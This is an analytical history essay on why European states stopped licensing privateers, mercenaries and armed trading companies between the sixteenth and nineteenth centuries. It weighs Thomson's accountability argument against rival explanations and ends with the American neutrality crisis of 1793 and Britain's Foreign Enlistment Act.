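# Why states stopped licensing private violence: accountability, entanglement and the rival explanations

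## Privateers, hired troops and company armies: what states licensed

From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, European governments routinely licensed private persons to fight abroad. Shipowners armed their vessels and hunted enemy merchant ships for profit. Rulers filled their regiments with foreigners or rented whole regiments from one another. Trading companies kept armies and fleets in Asia and governed large territories there. By 1900 governments had stopped licensing nearly all of this.

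In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, the political scientist Thomson (1994) grouped these practices as nonstate violence, meaning force that private persons or companies use across borders, with or without a state's permission. Earlier scholars had mostly studied mercenaries, privateers and trading companies separately. Grouping them draws attention to the role of permission. The same owner and crew could use the same armed ship for lawful warfare one year and for crime the next, depending on whether they had a state's written permission.

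### Privateers and pirates

A privateer was a privately owned armed ship that a state commissioned to seize enemy shipping in wartime. Its pay came from what it captured. Pirates did much the same without authority from any state.

The privateer's document, the letter of marque, began as a peacetime remedy. If a French ship robbed an English merchant, the merchant could obtain a letter allowing him to take goods of equal value from any French vessel he met. The practice rested on an old idea that a group is responsible for the wrongs of each member, and it was useful because kings then had no permanent embassies to settle such disputes. The English crown issued its first letter of marque in 1295, against Portugal. Henry III had introduced separate commissions for wartime raiding in 1243, on condition that he receive half the proceeds. Thomson explains that the two merged over time because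 each side in a war claimed to be the injured party, and by the eighteenth century a letter of marque was a wartime commission.

In Britain after 1739, Parliament had to pass an act at the start of each war before the Admiralty could issue letters of marque, according to the University of New Brunswick's *Letters of Marque*. The ship's commander then declared the vessel's details, guns, officers and crew to the High Court of Admiralty. The National Archives' *Registers of Declarations for Letters of Marque* cover 1689 to 1808. American owners also signed a bond, a sum they stood to lose if the captain broke the rules. *Letter of Marque / Privateer Commission* (Stein, 1992) records that by 1812 the bond was usually between $5,000 and $10,000, depending on the size of the ship or crew.

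The rules for privateers were specific. The Continental Congress' *Instructions To The Commanders Of Private Ships Or Vessels Of War*, which the rebel American colonies adopted on 3 April 1776, told captains which ships they could attack and which they had to let pass, such as those bringing settlers or bringing arms to friends of the American cause. A captain had to bring each captured ship into port. He had to hand its papers to a judge, with an affidavit that nobody had tampered with them, and send its master for examination under oath. He could not sell anything until the court ruled. A captain who broke the instructions forfeited his commission, faced an action on the bond and owed damages to anyone he had wronged.

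The last step was the prize court, which decided whether a capture was lawful. Crawford's *The Privateering Debate in Revolutionary America* (2011) describes the procedure. The captors published a claim against the ship and cargo in the newspapers, and ownership did not change until the court had decided whether the property belonged to the enemy. If it did, the sheriff sold it, and the privateer's owners, officers and crew divided what remained after costs by a formula they had signed before sailing. British naval and private captors together took more than 25,000 ships in the wars of 1793 to 1815, and The National Archives' *Introducing the printed prize appeals* counts just over 3,000 appeals from the lower courts' judgments. Four years from capture to a decree on appeal was quite usual.

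Because of this paperwork, an enemy who captured a privateer's crew was obliged to treat them as prisoners of war, while a pirate faced trial and execution. Crawford therefore rejects the common description of privateering as licensed piracy. A privateer who plundered ashore, murdered prisoners or failed to bring a prize to trial might be charged with piracy, but opening the cargo early was only theft.

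Two centuries earlier, before this system matured, licensed raiding was much harder to distinguish from piracy. Francis Drake extorted ransoms from two Spanish colonial cities by threatening to burn them, and received a knighthood. Walter Raleigh, also a knight, kept raiding Spanish America after England had made peace with Spain, assuming the crown would quietly tolerate it. The Spanish ambassador protested, and England executed Raleigh in 1618.

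Privateering was extensive by every count, though the counts differ. Thomson reports that French privateers seized about 2,100 English vessels between 1793 and 1796, and that the United States commissioned more than 2,500 privateers in its War of Independence. Elsewhere in the same book, Thomson gives the American figure as 792, close to Stein's "nearly 800". The larger number seems more accurate. Crawford finds that Congress alone commissioned at least 1,700 and Massachusetts another 600, and the encyclopedia article *Privateers and Privateering* reports that 2,768 vessels have been identified so far. Estimates of how many British ships American privateers captured vary even more, from about 600 to 3,176, and the higher figure includes 893 that the British recovered or ransomed.

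### Soldiers for hire

Scholars have never agreed on what makes someone a mercenary. The popular definition is someone who fights for a foreign employer for money, but motives are hard to establish. The foreigners who joined the International Brigades in the Spanish Civil War were paid, yet most people accept that they fought for political ideals. Thomson sets motive aside and studies two practices, enlisting in a foreign army and recruiting for one. A mercenary in this sense is a soldier who serves a foreign state or cause, whether they enlisted alone or their own ruler leased out their regiment.

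Kings turned to hired soldiers because feudal armies were poorly suited to attack. A knight owed about forty days of service a year and had no duty to serve abroad. In the twelfth century the English crown began to accept money in place of service, which it could spend on troops from anywhere. But independent bands of hired soldiers could be dangerous to their employers. In 1311 the Grand Catalan Company, some 6,500 men in the pay of the duke of Athens, turned on him and set up its own duchy, which lasted sixty-three years. Starting with Charles VII of France in 1445, monarchs dealt with this danger by absorbing foreign soldiers into their standing armies or by buying units from other rulers.

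In the eighteenth century foreigners made up about half the Prussian army, though their share ranged from 34 to 66 percent. They made up about a third of the French army, or 20 to 25 percent by other estimates that Thomson cites. Britain used 18,000 mercenaries against the American colonists and 33,000 in its war with France in 1793. The Dutch hired foreign troops and also rented out their own. Renting out troops was a main source of income for some German princes. William, who ruled Hesse-Cassel as landgrave in the 1750s, said "these troops are our Peru", a reference to the riches Spain drew from its colony.

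### Companies with armies

A chartered company was a trading company that a government gave a monopoly and the powers to raise troops, make war and govern territory. Thomson calls it a mercantile company. It dates from the sixteenth century, later than privateers and mercenaries.

Charters gave trading companies broad military and diplomatic powers. The Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter let it make treaties, wage defensive war, build fortresses and enlist soldiers, who swore loyalty to both the company and the States-General, the Dutch assembly. The English East India Company's 1661 charter let it make war or peace with any non-Christian ruler. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in what is now Canada, received the right to have its own armies and navies in 1670.

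The companies used these powers in very different ways. At one Hudson's Bay fort the garrison consisted of tailors, masons, blacksmiths and labourers. The English East India Company had about 9,000 Indian soldiers in 1765 and 100,000 by 1782, and it conquered most of the subcontinent. The Dutch company spent 1.72 million florins, almost a third of its starting capital, on forts in the Moluccas, the spice islands of present-day Indonesia, between 1605 and 1612. Some early Dutch investors sold their shares when they learned that the charter provided for even defensive war, saying that they had gone into business to trade peacefully.

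Defenders of the companies argued that distant trade needed forts, and that nobody would pay for forts if rival merchants could shelter behind them for free, so the companies needed a monopoly. Thomson sides with the economists Anderson and Tollison, who doubted this. They pointed out that the companies were selling cannon to the same peoples the forts were supposed to protect them from, and concluded that the forts served mainly to keep competitors out.

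The companies varied in how private they were. The French and Portuguese ones were in effect state enterprises, the Dutch ones were closest to being merchants' businesses, and the English ones were somewhere in between.

### Three questions about any armed force

Thomson compares these different bodies by asking three questions: who decides on the use of the force, who owns it (the soldiers' labour as well as the weapons and money), and whether it goes where an authority sends it for political reasons or to whoever makes it worthwhile. Thomson's grid places the leased regiment by how it is allocated, and the standing army, the privateer and the pirate by ownership, but all three questions can be asked of each.

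| Force | Who decides on its use | Who owns it | How it is allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing army | The state | The state | By authority |
| Leased regiment | The state | The ruler who leases it out | By the market, for a fee |
| Privateer | The state | Private investors | By the market, for prize money |
| Pirate | The crew | The crew | By the market, for plunder |

The main difference between a privateer and a pirate is who decides to use force, and the state's commission created that difference. A leased regiment resembles a standing army except that money determines where it fights. States therefore had to change different things to end each practice. They could stop leasing regiments and still own their armies, but to do without privateers they had to put every ship that fought for them under their own command.

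The chartered companies don't fit the grid well. Governments chose the enemy for privateers, but a company's charter gave it the power to make peace and much of the decision to go to war. The English East India Company deposed Indian rulers on its own judgment, with its own troops and for its own revenue, all legally under English law. Thomson argues that these companies made the distinction between state and private actors meaningless.

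### What rulers gained

Rulers were short of money, and private force let them fight without first raising taxes. With privateers, the treasury did not have to find the money for the ships, but other parts of the war effort suffered. As Crawford shows, Americans complained from 1776 onwards that privateers were bidding up the price of naval guns and drawing men away from the navy and the army, and in April 1777 Massachusetts barred privateers from taking men from any town that had not filled its quota of soldiers. American Heritage, a history magazine, therefore overstates the case a little when it describes privateers as inflicting military and economic damage at no expense to the government.

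Successful ventures also brought in revenue. Drake's plunder of Peru repaid his backers, including Queen Elizabeth, forty-seven times over. In the War of 1812 the American government took between 30 and 40 percent of the value of prizes, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *David and Goliath*. States took a smaller share when they needed ships more. Henry VIII, at war with France in 1544, let privateers keep everything they took, and an English act of 1708 did the same and added a bounty for each prisoner. Company charters also appealed to English kings because Parliament did not control the payments they brought in.

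Licensing also gave rulers plausible deniability, since they could share a venture's gains but call it private when it caused trouble. Thomson dates the idea to about 1600 and quotes the advice that James I of England received on the Virginia Company, which proposed to settle land that Spain claimed. If the colony failed or Spain objected, the king could reply that "It is but the attempt of private gentlemen". If it prospered, the settlers were his subjects and he could take his share. This worked only if other governments accepted the excuse, and they became less and less willing to do so.

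### When the licensing stopped

The practices ended at different times and by different means. These are the main dates in Thomson's account:

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1794 | The United States bans recruitment and enlistment on its soil for foreign armies, with narrow exceptions |
| 1796 | The Dutch revolutionary state dissolves the Dutch East India Company and takes over its territories and debts |
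| 1819 and 1870 | Britain restricts its subjects' service in foreign forces |
| 1856 | Seven powers sign the Declaration of Paris, which abolishes privateering |
| 1858 | The British crown takes over the East India Company's powers of government |
| 1870 | The Hudson's Bay Company's lands pass to Canada, and the company carries on as an ordinary business |

Governments ended hired soldiering through national laws, which they adopted one at a time. Forty-nine states had passed some permanent restriction by 1938. States had treated privateering as legitimate for nearly six centuries before a single treaty abolished it. The companies that kept armies went bankrupt, merged or lost their powers one by one.

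Privateers, hired troops and company armies had served rulers well for a long time and had cost them little. Why did states give them up, and why did they do so within about a hundred years of one another?

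## The argument from accountability and entanglement

Thomson's answer is that other governments made private force too troublesome to keep. Gradually they stopped accepting plausible deniability, and came to treat violence that left a state's territory as that state's responsibility. *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* makes the case through several chapters of history and never lists the steps. In order, they are:

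1. Rulers license private force because it brings them wealth and power cheaply.
2. The people they license pursue ends of their own.
3. When those people do harm abroad, the victims' rulers refuse the excuse that the acts were private.
4. The cost of answering for the harm comes to exceed the gain.
5. So states stop licensing.

The argument fits hired soldiers best, because a country that wanted to stay neutral in a war risked losing that status if its citizens were fighting for one side. The argument fits privateers less well. Neutral states complained about privateers for more than a century, but the ban of 1856 came from a bargain among the great powers. Britain wanted the ban mainly to protect its merchant ships from other countries' privateers, and much less to avoid answering for its own. With the trading companies, the trouble arose when European governments negotiated peace settlements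 and needed to know who ruled the land the companies held.

### Four kinds of trouble

Licensing private force caused rulers four kinds of trouble, which are easy to confuse.

One problem was loss of control, where the people a ruler paid or licensed did something the ruler did not want. In 1500 Duke Ludovico of Milan had seven thousand Swiss mercenaries, and the French army invading his lands had six thousand. Before the battle, the Swiss captains from both sides met and agreed that only the men on the French side had official permission to serve, so Ludovico's troops abandoned him. This was a disaster for the duke, but it gave no other government cause to complain.

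Accountability means that other states hold a state answerable for violence committed by people under its authority or from its territory. They can do this even when the state has not lost control of those people. If a privateer does exactly what his commission allows, the victim's ruler can still demand payment from the state that issued it.

Entanglement occurs when private persons' acts draw a state into a dispute or war. Accountability can limit it, because a government that punishes the offender or compensates the victim gives the other side less reason to escalate.

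Finally, private forces sometimes turned on their own state. In 1741 the Royal Navy sent two ships to look for the Northwest Passage and pressed the Hudson's Bay Company to house the crews over the winter. When the ships arrived, the company's local manager fired a volley across their bows. In 1761 British forces took the French settlement of Pondichéry in India, and the East India Company demanded it as company property. The company threatened to stop feeding the king's troops, and the government gave in.

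Thomson's chapter on the unintended consequences of licensing covers all four together, but they support different conclusions. A king whose company fired on his navy had a reason to disarm it even if no foreign ruler complained. Only accountability and entanglement involve other governments, so only they support the claim that pressure from those governments ended the practices.

### Wealth and power at low cost

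Strong evidence shows that rulers gained from private force. Drake's voyages made profits, leased regiments brought in income, and the Dutch West India Company's capture of the Spanish silver fleet in 1628 yielded eleven million guilders and a 75 percent dividend for shareholders. Thomson also credits Elizabethan raiders with much of England's naval superiority over Spain.

The military value is harder to establish than the profit. In the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), Britain lost more than twice as much shipping as France, but France still had to accept a humiliating peace.

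A deeper objection is that rulers who issued licences were partly using private force that already existed. Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, points out that before states had strong navies, merchants armed their own ships to protect their cargoes, and these ships were the main force at sea. If this is right, an explanation has to cover why merchants stopped needing to arm their ships as well as why governments stopped issuing licences.

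### Agents with their own ends

A privateer had two jobs that could conflict. Schnakenbourg (2017) explains in *A Challenge to State Authority* that a captain had to attack every enemy he met as a military auxiliary, but looked for rich ships, whoever owned them, when he sailed for profit. Because enemy and neutral ships used the same waters, he was constantly tempted to seize neutral ships.

The French crown tried hard to control its privateers. A royal ordinance of 1681 required each privateer to deposit 15,000 livres. From 1695 a central council, whose members the king appointed and could dismiss at will, judged every capture, and the Admiralty took a tenth of the value. Yet Schnakenbourg finds a considerable gap between the crown's orders and what privateers did. Britain had the same problem during the Seven Years' War, when some British privateers captured ships that British prize courts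 had only just released.

Thomson sees a dilemma here, because privateers took risks for profit and every rule that increased the government's control reduced that profit. English privateers had been dividing their captures with a long list of officials and were contributing less to the country's naval strength, so Henry VIII gave up his share in 1544.

However, governments could control privateers better when they wanted to. In 1758, after British insurers suffered mounting losses, the government set a minimum size for privateering vessels and required proper security from their owners. This removed the small fishing boats that had behaved worst and improved the conduct of the larger ships. Thomson blames rulers more than their agents, because rulers wanted as much freedom and as little responsibility as possible. But if rulers' own choices caused the trouble, they could also have reduced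 it without giving up licensed private violence.

### Refusing the excuse

Plenty of evidence shows that governments held one another answerable for privateers. In a commercial treaty of 1674, England and the Dutch Republic each promised to punish privateers who harmed the other and to make them compensate their victims. During the Seven Years' War, the Danish ambassador at Versailles complained regularly about French attacks in Danish waters, and the Amsterdam admiralty complained about attacks in Dutch waters. In 1758 Denmark accused the French captain François Thurot of entering a Norwegian port and plundering a ship there. France agreed to compensate the victims and planned to recover the money from the sale of Thurot's prizes.

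Diplomacy also influenced prize court rulings. In 1704 the Count of Toulouse, head of the French prize council, wrote that the king often ordered it to rule against the written law for reasons of state, sometimes to release goods to his allies. Two years later France released a ship at the request of the Swedish king's representative, although its flag was "the only thing Swedish about" it.

But all this happened long before states gave up privateering. Even the earliest letters of marque held a group liable for one member's wrongs. The victims also wanted discipline and compensation, and did not ask for an end to licensing. By Schnakenbourg's account, a state had a duty to punish privateers who exceeded their commissions, and neutrals could lawfully protest only if it failed. This kind of accountability may even have helped privateering survive, since it let governments settle disputes without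 abandoning the practice.

### From cost to abolition

The claim that the costs came to exceed the gains has the least support. Thomson gives many examples of costs but never compares them with the gains. During the Seven Years' War, Britain calmed neutral states only by passing new penalties, paying privateers to accept naval discipline and giving back captured ships. Despite these costs, Britain went on licensing privateers until the end of the Napoleonic Wars, half a century later.

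The balance may have shifted because the gains from privateering shrank. Hillmann and Gathmann (2010), in *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*, collected data on 2,483 British privateering cruises between 1688 and 1815. They found that privateering could be a flourishing business and harmed enemy trade, but that merchants gradually left it as overseas trade expanded and the revenues from raiding fell. If so, privateering mattered less to governments' own merchants each decade, and governments could have given it up even if foreign complaints had not grown worse.

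A government also need not abolish licensed private violence once it does more harm than good. It can tighten the rules or narrow the list of permitted targets instead. In the 1850s the United States proposed to protect private property at sea from capture and keep the right to commission privateers, and Thomson regards tighter regulation as a real alternative to the ban. In her general account, states first exploited private force, then regulated it, then banned it when regulation failed. The British measures of 1758, however, suggest that regulation sometimes worked.

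### Four early incidents

Four incidents from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries help to separate the different kinds of trouble. All four come from Thomson's book.

James I lost control of Raleigh, whose peacetime raids went against the king's declared policy. Spain held James responsible, and he had Raleigh executed. English privateering declined for a while, but after 1744, when British merchants began investing heavily in it, the old abuses returned.

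Henry Morgan's attack on Panama ended differently. After England seized Jamaica from Spain in 1655, the island's governor handed out letters of marque freely, to French and Dutch adventurers as well as English ones. In 1670 Spain recognised English rule in Jamaica in exchange for a promise to restrain such raids. When news of Morgan's attack then reached Europe, Spain called him a pirate, while the English considered him a lawful privateer. The English government publicly accepted responsibility by arresting the governor and summoning Morgan home to answer for his offences, but it punished neither man and later rewarded both. The governor went back to Jamaica as chief justice, and Morgan received a knighthood and became lieutenant-governor and a judge of the island's admiralty court.

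The Mughal emperor, who ruled much of India, took a more direct approach. In 1693 a North American privateer captured a Mughal ship carrying £100,000 in coin, and pirates went to Madagascar in large numbers hoping to do the same. After an English pirate took one of the emperor's own ships, the emperor seized East India Company property and imprisoned fifty of its employees. He also declared Europeans trading with India responsible for the safety of his ships. The company asked London for naval help and for permission to prosecute pirates. London refused both and offered a reward for the pirates' capture. When the company began escorting the emperor's ships itself, the pirates started attacking company ships, which they had previously left alone. The navy sent four warships to Madagascar in 1699.

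The emperor held one group of English people responsible for what another group had done, because most of the pirates spoke English. Thomson treats this as evidence that accountability could have developed differently, with states answerable for their own nationals' violence anywhere rather than for violence launched from their territory. England would then have had to answer for English pirates based in Madagascar, but not for foreigners who sailed from an English port.

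In the last case, after a British privateer attacked a Prussian subject's ship, Frederick II of Prussia seized the Silesian loan, money that English subjects had lent him, and used the interest to compensate the injured merchants. Thomson does not say that the privateer had broken his instructions, so Britain may have been held accountable without having lost control of him. The direct cost fell on the English lenders rather than on the government that had issued the licence.

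| Incident | Had the ruler lost control? | Did another ruler demand an answer? | What dispute followed? | Did private force turn on its own side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raleigh, 1618 | Yes | Yes, and James executed him | A Spanish protest | No |
| Morgan at Panama | Doubtful, since England considered him licensed | Yes, but England punished nobody | A Spanish protest | No |
| Mughal reprisals, 1690s | Yes, over pirates without a licence | Yes, from the company | Seizures, prisoners and a naval expedition | Yes, pirates attacked company ships |
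| Silesian loan | Unclear | Yes, and Frederick took the money himself | A seizure of private loans | No |

In every case another ruler demanded an answer, but the state kept licensing private force. The incidents are also better evidence of accountability than of entanglement, because they caused protests and reprisals, but Thomson reports no war between states that arose from any of them.

### What changed

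Rulers therefore knew about these problems for some two hundred years before they abolished the practices. For the argument to hold, something must have changed around 1800, and Thomson offers three candidates.

The simplest explanation is that rulers wanted the same things as before but learned that private force had unintended consequences. This is hard to accept by itself, because ambassadors had been explaining those consequences to rulers since Raleigh's time.

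Another possible explanation is that no state could govern the oceans. Thomson argues that until about 1800 this left it unclear who should answer for violence at sea. As European trade and settlement expanded, more violence took place beyond any government's reach, so states had to agree on some rules. The argument works for pirates, who had no government behind them, but it works poorly for privateers. As Schnakenbourg shows, the law of privateering already rested on the tie between a king and the subjects he had licensed, and a captain's commission and flag identified who was responsible wherever he sailed.

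The third candidate is republican government. A king could license a man to raid, withdraw the licence and treat him as a pirate, then pardon him and license him again. Citizens had more settled rights and duties, and governments had to decide whether these included a right to fight abroad. A state that claimed to draw its authority from its citizens also found it harder to deny responsibility for their violence.

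Thomson supports this with three observations. The solutions came from states with strong legal traditions, such as the United States, Switzerland and Britain, rather than from bureaucratic states such as France, Spain and Prussia. Lasting change came through law more than force. All the practices except piracy ended after the American and French revolutions.

The American law of 1794 on foreign enlistment fits the argument well, but much else does not. According to her own list of national laws, France restricted foreign enlistment in 1804, fifteen years before Britain and almost fifty before Switzerland. A French count, Walewski, drafted the declaration that banned privateering. All seven original signatories were monarchies, while the United States, the leading republic, refused to join.

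The argument is more convincing if the scope of accountability widened. In the eighteenth century a government had to discipline the people it had licensed. By 1900 it had to answer for any violence that left its territory, licensed or not. Private force might still be cheap, but a ruler could no longer avoid responsibility by calling a venture private. This would explain how states could license private violence for so long while being accountable for it, and then stop. It does not explain why the wider duty arose, and for that Thomson still has to rely on the growth of European expansion and citizenship.

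### Pressure from abroad, an unplanned result and the role of power

Thomson draws three wider conclusions from the history, which are that the pressure came from other rulers and not from society, that nobody intended the overall result, and that physical power did not decide the outcome.

According to the final chapter, governments dealt with complaints about one practice at a time, so nobody had to plan the end of private force as a whole. A weak state could sometimes win a dispute over one of these complaints, so no dominant power had to write the rules. Each government also benefited from foreign demands, which gave it a reason to take new powers over its own people.

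There is good evidence that society often resisted. Political lobbies in eighteenth-century Britain defended privateering. When Lord Bellomont became governor of New York in 1698 with orders to suppress the trade in pirated goods, the customs collector, sheriff and constables refused to follow his instructions, and local merchants asked London to recall him.

But some people did want change. Thomson's statement that "Nobody said that nonstate violence was wrong so it should be eliminated" may be true of private force as a whole, but it is not true of privateering. Crawford describes four petitions from peace societies to abolish privateering, which the United States Congress considered after December 1819. Like opponents of the War of 1812 before them, the petitioners objected on moral grounds that privateers preyed on harmless civilians for money. They did not persuade the government, which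 was still defending privateering in 1856. British insurers had more success in 1758, though they obtained only tighter rules. Thomson also acknowledges that the book does not explain how governments overcame the investors and other supporters of private force at home.

The claim that nobody intended the result holds only for the result as a whole. The governments that banned privateering in 1856 did so deliberately, but they did not plan for their treaty to form part of a wider change, alongside national laws on enlistment and the end of company rule. Thomson calls the separate steps largely unrelated, but she also says that once states had taken control of one kind of private force, an "upward spiral" carried them on to the others and could not reverse. These claims are in some tension, because if the steps were unrelated, it is unclear what carried the process forward. The process also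 did reverse for a time. Strang (1994), reviewing the book in *Contemporary Sociology*, notes that private companies briefly reappeared when European states divided up Africa.

Thomson has some striking examples that count against power as the explanation. The United States was weak in 1794, yet other countries adopted restrictions like its own. Britain, the strongest naval power, questioned the use of both mercenaries and privateers but sought an international ban only on privateers. Frederick's seizure of the loan is similar evidence, since he found a way to make British subjects pay for what a British privateer had done. But Thomson also says that the great powers as a group dominated the process. Outside Europe, force often settled the matter. Corsairs from Algiers and Malta, who raided under licence from local rulers, stopped when France took control of those places. Thomson says that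 European rulers made the rules and imposed them on others, but in the 1690s the Mughal emperor was enforcing one against Europeans.

### One case, and other ways to read it

Thomson acknowledges that a true comparison is impossible, because the end of private force is a single event and the practices involved are not independent of one another. The book therefore relies on historical narrative. Thomson presents no new data, and looks for the immediate causes of each change and for similarities between them.

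The same few states licensed privateers, hired troops and chartered companies, often in the same wars. If all three practices declined in those states during one century, anything else that changed there at the time could also be the cause. So agreement between the three histories is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had happened in separate parts of the world.

Mabee argues that it is misleading to divide force in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries into state and nonstate, or to ask whether a market or an authority allocated it, because European kings of the time treated their realms almost as personal estates. He also thinks that Thomson pays too much attention to whether violence was legitimate and too little to the economy that made it useful. On his account, piracy and privateering declined as navies took over the protection of merchant ships, trade monopolies gave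 way to trade between empires, and industrial capitalism developed.

The criticism is fair for much of the period, unless it means that people at the time could not tell public from private. James I's advisers on the Virginia Company relied on that distinction and expected Spain to recognise it. The boundary was unclear partly because rulers found it useful to keep it that way.

Strang is more sympathetic. He agrees that the disappearance of private force is hard to explain by simple calculation, since one might expect rich countries to hire soldiers from poor ones, much as they contract out other work. He finds two causes in the book, the growth of regular relations between states and closer ties between each state and its population. He suspects a third, which Thomson leaves implicit: states became able to maintain their own permanent forces.

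## Neutral states and citizens who fought in foreign wars

The early incidents led to protests and reprisals, but none drew a state into a war. A better test of entanglement is the case of a state that wanted to stay out of a war in which its citizens were fighting. The United States was in this position in 1793, and Britain several times during the nineteenth century.

### What a neutral state owed

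A neutral state stays out of a war, and its neutrality depends on the warring states accepting its conduct as impartial. For centuries neutrality required very little. Thomson traces the official use of the word to 1408, when it meant only that a state was not fighting. As late as 1788, Denmark gave Russia the help it had promised by treaty for a war against Sweden, while declaring itself at peace with Sweden. Sweden objected that this was not neutral, but no other government agreed.

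The rules on private persons were even less clear. American officials relied mainly on the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who wrote that neutral states had a duty to help neither side unless a treaty required it, and not to refuse one side what they gave the other. He said that neutrals could not supply troops, but he did not say how closely a government had to watch its subjects. A government that wanted to stay neutral therefore had to guess what the warring states would tolerate.

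This gave the warring states leverage. A government cannot become neutral simply by declaring it, because either side can reject the claim and treat the country as an enemy. It also has to satisfy both sides. If it enforces a rule more strictly against one side than the other, the side treated more strictly has grounds to suspect it of favouring the enemy. England could dismiss Spanish complaints about Morgan's raid on Panama, but a government trying to stay neutral has to take such complaints seriously.

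### The crisis of 1793

Early in 1793 the French revolutionaries executed their king and declared war on Britain. A 1778 treaty obliged the United States to let French ships bring captured vessels into its ports and to refuse France's enemies the same right. But the United States also depended on trade with Britain, which paid for much of the new federal government, according to Ingram (2018) in *Replacing the “Sword of War” with the “Scales of Justice”*, and it had no forces that could fight either power.

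President Washington expected privateers to cause trouble, and on 12 April he wrote to Alexander Hamilton, his treasury secretary, that he believed American owners were already preparing ships. His proclamation of 22 April told citizens to behave impartially and threatened to prosecute anyone who broke the law of nations, the customary law between states. It avoided the word "neutrality" because Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, had objected to declaring it. No statute supported the threat, and Congress was not due to meet until December.

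The new French minister, Edmond-Charles Genet, had already sent several privateers to sea from Charleston, South Carolina, with Americans among their crews. The Gazette of the United States later printed his instructions, which promised him blank letters of marque for any French or American shipowner who applied.

One of his recruits was Gideon Henfield, a sailor from Massachusetts who had served on a privateer in the War of Independence and had been a prisoner of the British. Stranded in Charleston after a robbery, he joined the privateer *Citizen Genet* as a prize master, the officer who takes charge of a captured ship. In early May the privateer captured the British ship *William* off Virginia, and Henfield sailed her to Philadelphia, then the American capital.

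The British minister, George Hammond, protested at once. Jefferson replied on 5 June that the capture "can in no wise be imputed to" the United States, because it had happened in the first days of the war and the privateer had sailed from a distant port before the government could have known about it. But he accepted a duty to punish Americans who took part, and said that Henfield was in prison awaiting trial and that the government would prosecute any others involved.

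Over the summer the United States accepted more responsibility. On 7 August Jefferson asked France to return ships captured by privateers that had been armed in American ports, and promised Britain that such privateers would no longer find shelter there. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson (Secretary of State) to George Hammond*, dated 5 September, he named three captured British ships, the *Lovely Lass*, the *Prince William Henry* and the *Jane of Dublin*. If the government could not recover them, he wrote, the president considered the United States bound to pay compensation. In the rest of the letter, reprinted in *English Neutrality*, a pamphlet from a later dispute over the warship *Alabama*, Jefferson proposed that the customs collector and the British consul appoint valuers to assess losses on ships captured between 5 June and 7 August.

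American officials refused to pay for the *William*. The dates suggest that Jefferson was in effect accepting liability only where the government could have stopped the harm and had not tried to. On 5 June he was still arguing that nobody in the government could have prevented the first captures, but he could not argue this after that date. He also refused to pay for ships taken after 7 August, because by then the government was enforcing its policy. The War Department's *Capture of the Brig "Nancy"* records that in September the governor of Connecticut even used militia to take back a British brig from two French privateers. Ingram's explanation, that officials considered the capture of the *William* a French act and feared having to pay whenever an American had served on the capturing ship, fits less well because French privateers had taken the other three ships as well.

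### Henfield's trial and the Act of 1794

Prosecuting Henfield was difficult because no statute made his conduct a crime. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice John Jay, Henfield’s Case (1793)* notes that nobody had yet brought a federal prosecution for a crime Congress had not defined. Attorney General Edmund Randolph had doubts about the case but wrote that even if it failed, "it will vindicate the sincerity of our neutrality".

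At the trial in July, the prosecutor, William Rawle, explained how one sailor could start a war. Britain had to treat an American with a French commission as an enemy rather than a pirate, and it could then hold his conduct against his country as a cause of war. If Britain treated him as an enemy without good reason, the United States would have to intervene on his behalf, which could also lead to war.

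Nobody disputed the facts, and the judges told the jury that such conduct was a crime. The jury deliberated for several days and acquitted him. Newspapers praised the jurors for upholding the right of free men to fight for liberty.

Britain did not protest Henfield's acquittal, and Ingram offers two reasons. Randolph learned from a juror that the jury thought Henfield had not known he was breaking the law, so the verdict did not reject the government's view of the law. American officials were also still trying to get the *William* released, which was Britain's main aim. Britain's response weakens Rawle's argument that leaving Henfield unpunished would give Britain a cause of war. Britain cared more about recovering its ships than about punishing American sailors, and the attempt to convict Henfield may have been enough to satisfy it.

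The verdict caused more trouble at home. It suggested that juries would not punish Americans for helping France. A federal court in Savannah also acquitted men accused of arming a French privateer. Washington considered calling Congress back early.

The Neutrality Act of 1794 made it a crime, within the United States, to enlist in a foreign state's forces or recruit others for them, to arm a ship for a foreign state at war, or to launch a military expedition against a country with which the United States was at peace. It also barred citizens from accepting and using a foreign commission within the United States. Prosecutors could now charge people with a defined offence. In *United States v. Guinet* (1795), they charged Guinet with helping to arm a French ship in the Delaware River. The act became more important in 1812, when the Supreme Court ruled out federal prosecutions for crimes that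 no statute defined.

Under the act, Americans could still go abroad and enlist to fight for other countries, and anyone could lawfully urge them to do so. Congress had stopped foreign powers from using the United States as a base, which was the main thing other states demanded of a neutral.

### Why equal access was not enough

Britain faced a similar problem during the Spanish American wars of independence, when more than 5,000 British volunteers set out to join the rebels. *The Foreign Enlistment Act, International Law, and British Politics, 1819–2014* (Arielli, Frei and Van Hulle, 2015) shows that Spain, Britain's ally, had been asking for measures against the volunteers since 1813. The government threatened to stop the half-pay of retired officers who joined the rebels, but recruiting continued. Older statutes banned service with a foreign "prince, state, or potentate", but Britain had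 not recognised the rebels as any of these. The government's lawyers recommended copying the American act, and Parliament passed the Foreign Enlistment Act in 1819.

Opponents of the bill suggested letting both sides recruit in Britain. Lord Bathurst, a minister, answered by asking the Lords to imagine Britain fighting its own rebellious colonies while France let both sides hire French soldiers. The French could say that Britain was as free to recruit as the rebels, but that its cause was so unpopular that "not a man will enlist under your banners". France could hardly be called neutral, because all the help would go to the rebels even though the same rule applied to both sides.

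Thomson argues more broadly from this speech that equal access might have been enough when soldiers fought for whoever paid them, because both sides could then buy the same help. But by the early nineteenth century volunteers were choosing sides by political sympathy, so a government that left the choice to them was in practice letting public opinion decide which side its country helped.

In 1823, during the Greek revolt against Turkey, Lord Althorp moved to repeal the Foreign Enlistment Act. He argued that Britain would be just as neutral if it let both sides recruit as if it barred both. The debate, recorded in Hansard's *Foreign Enlistment Bill*, included an appeal to the example of ancient Athens, which let both Corinth and Sparta recruit on its territory and still counted as strictly neutral. George Canning, the foreign secretary, replied that repeal might look like a favour to one side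 and drag Britain into a war with Turkey.

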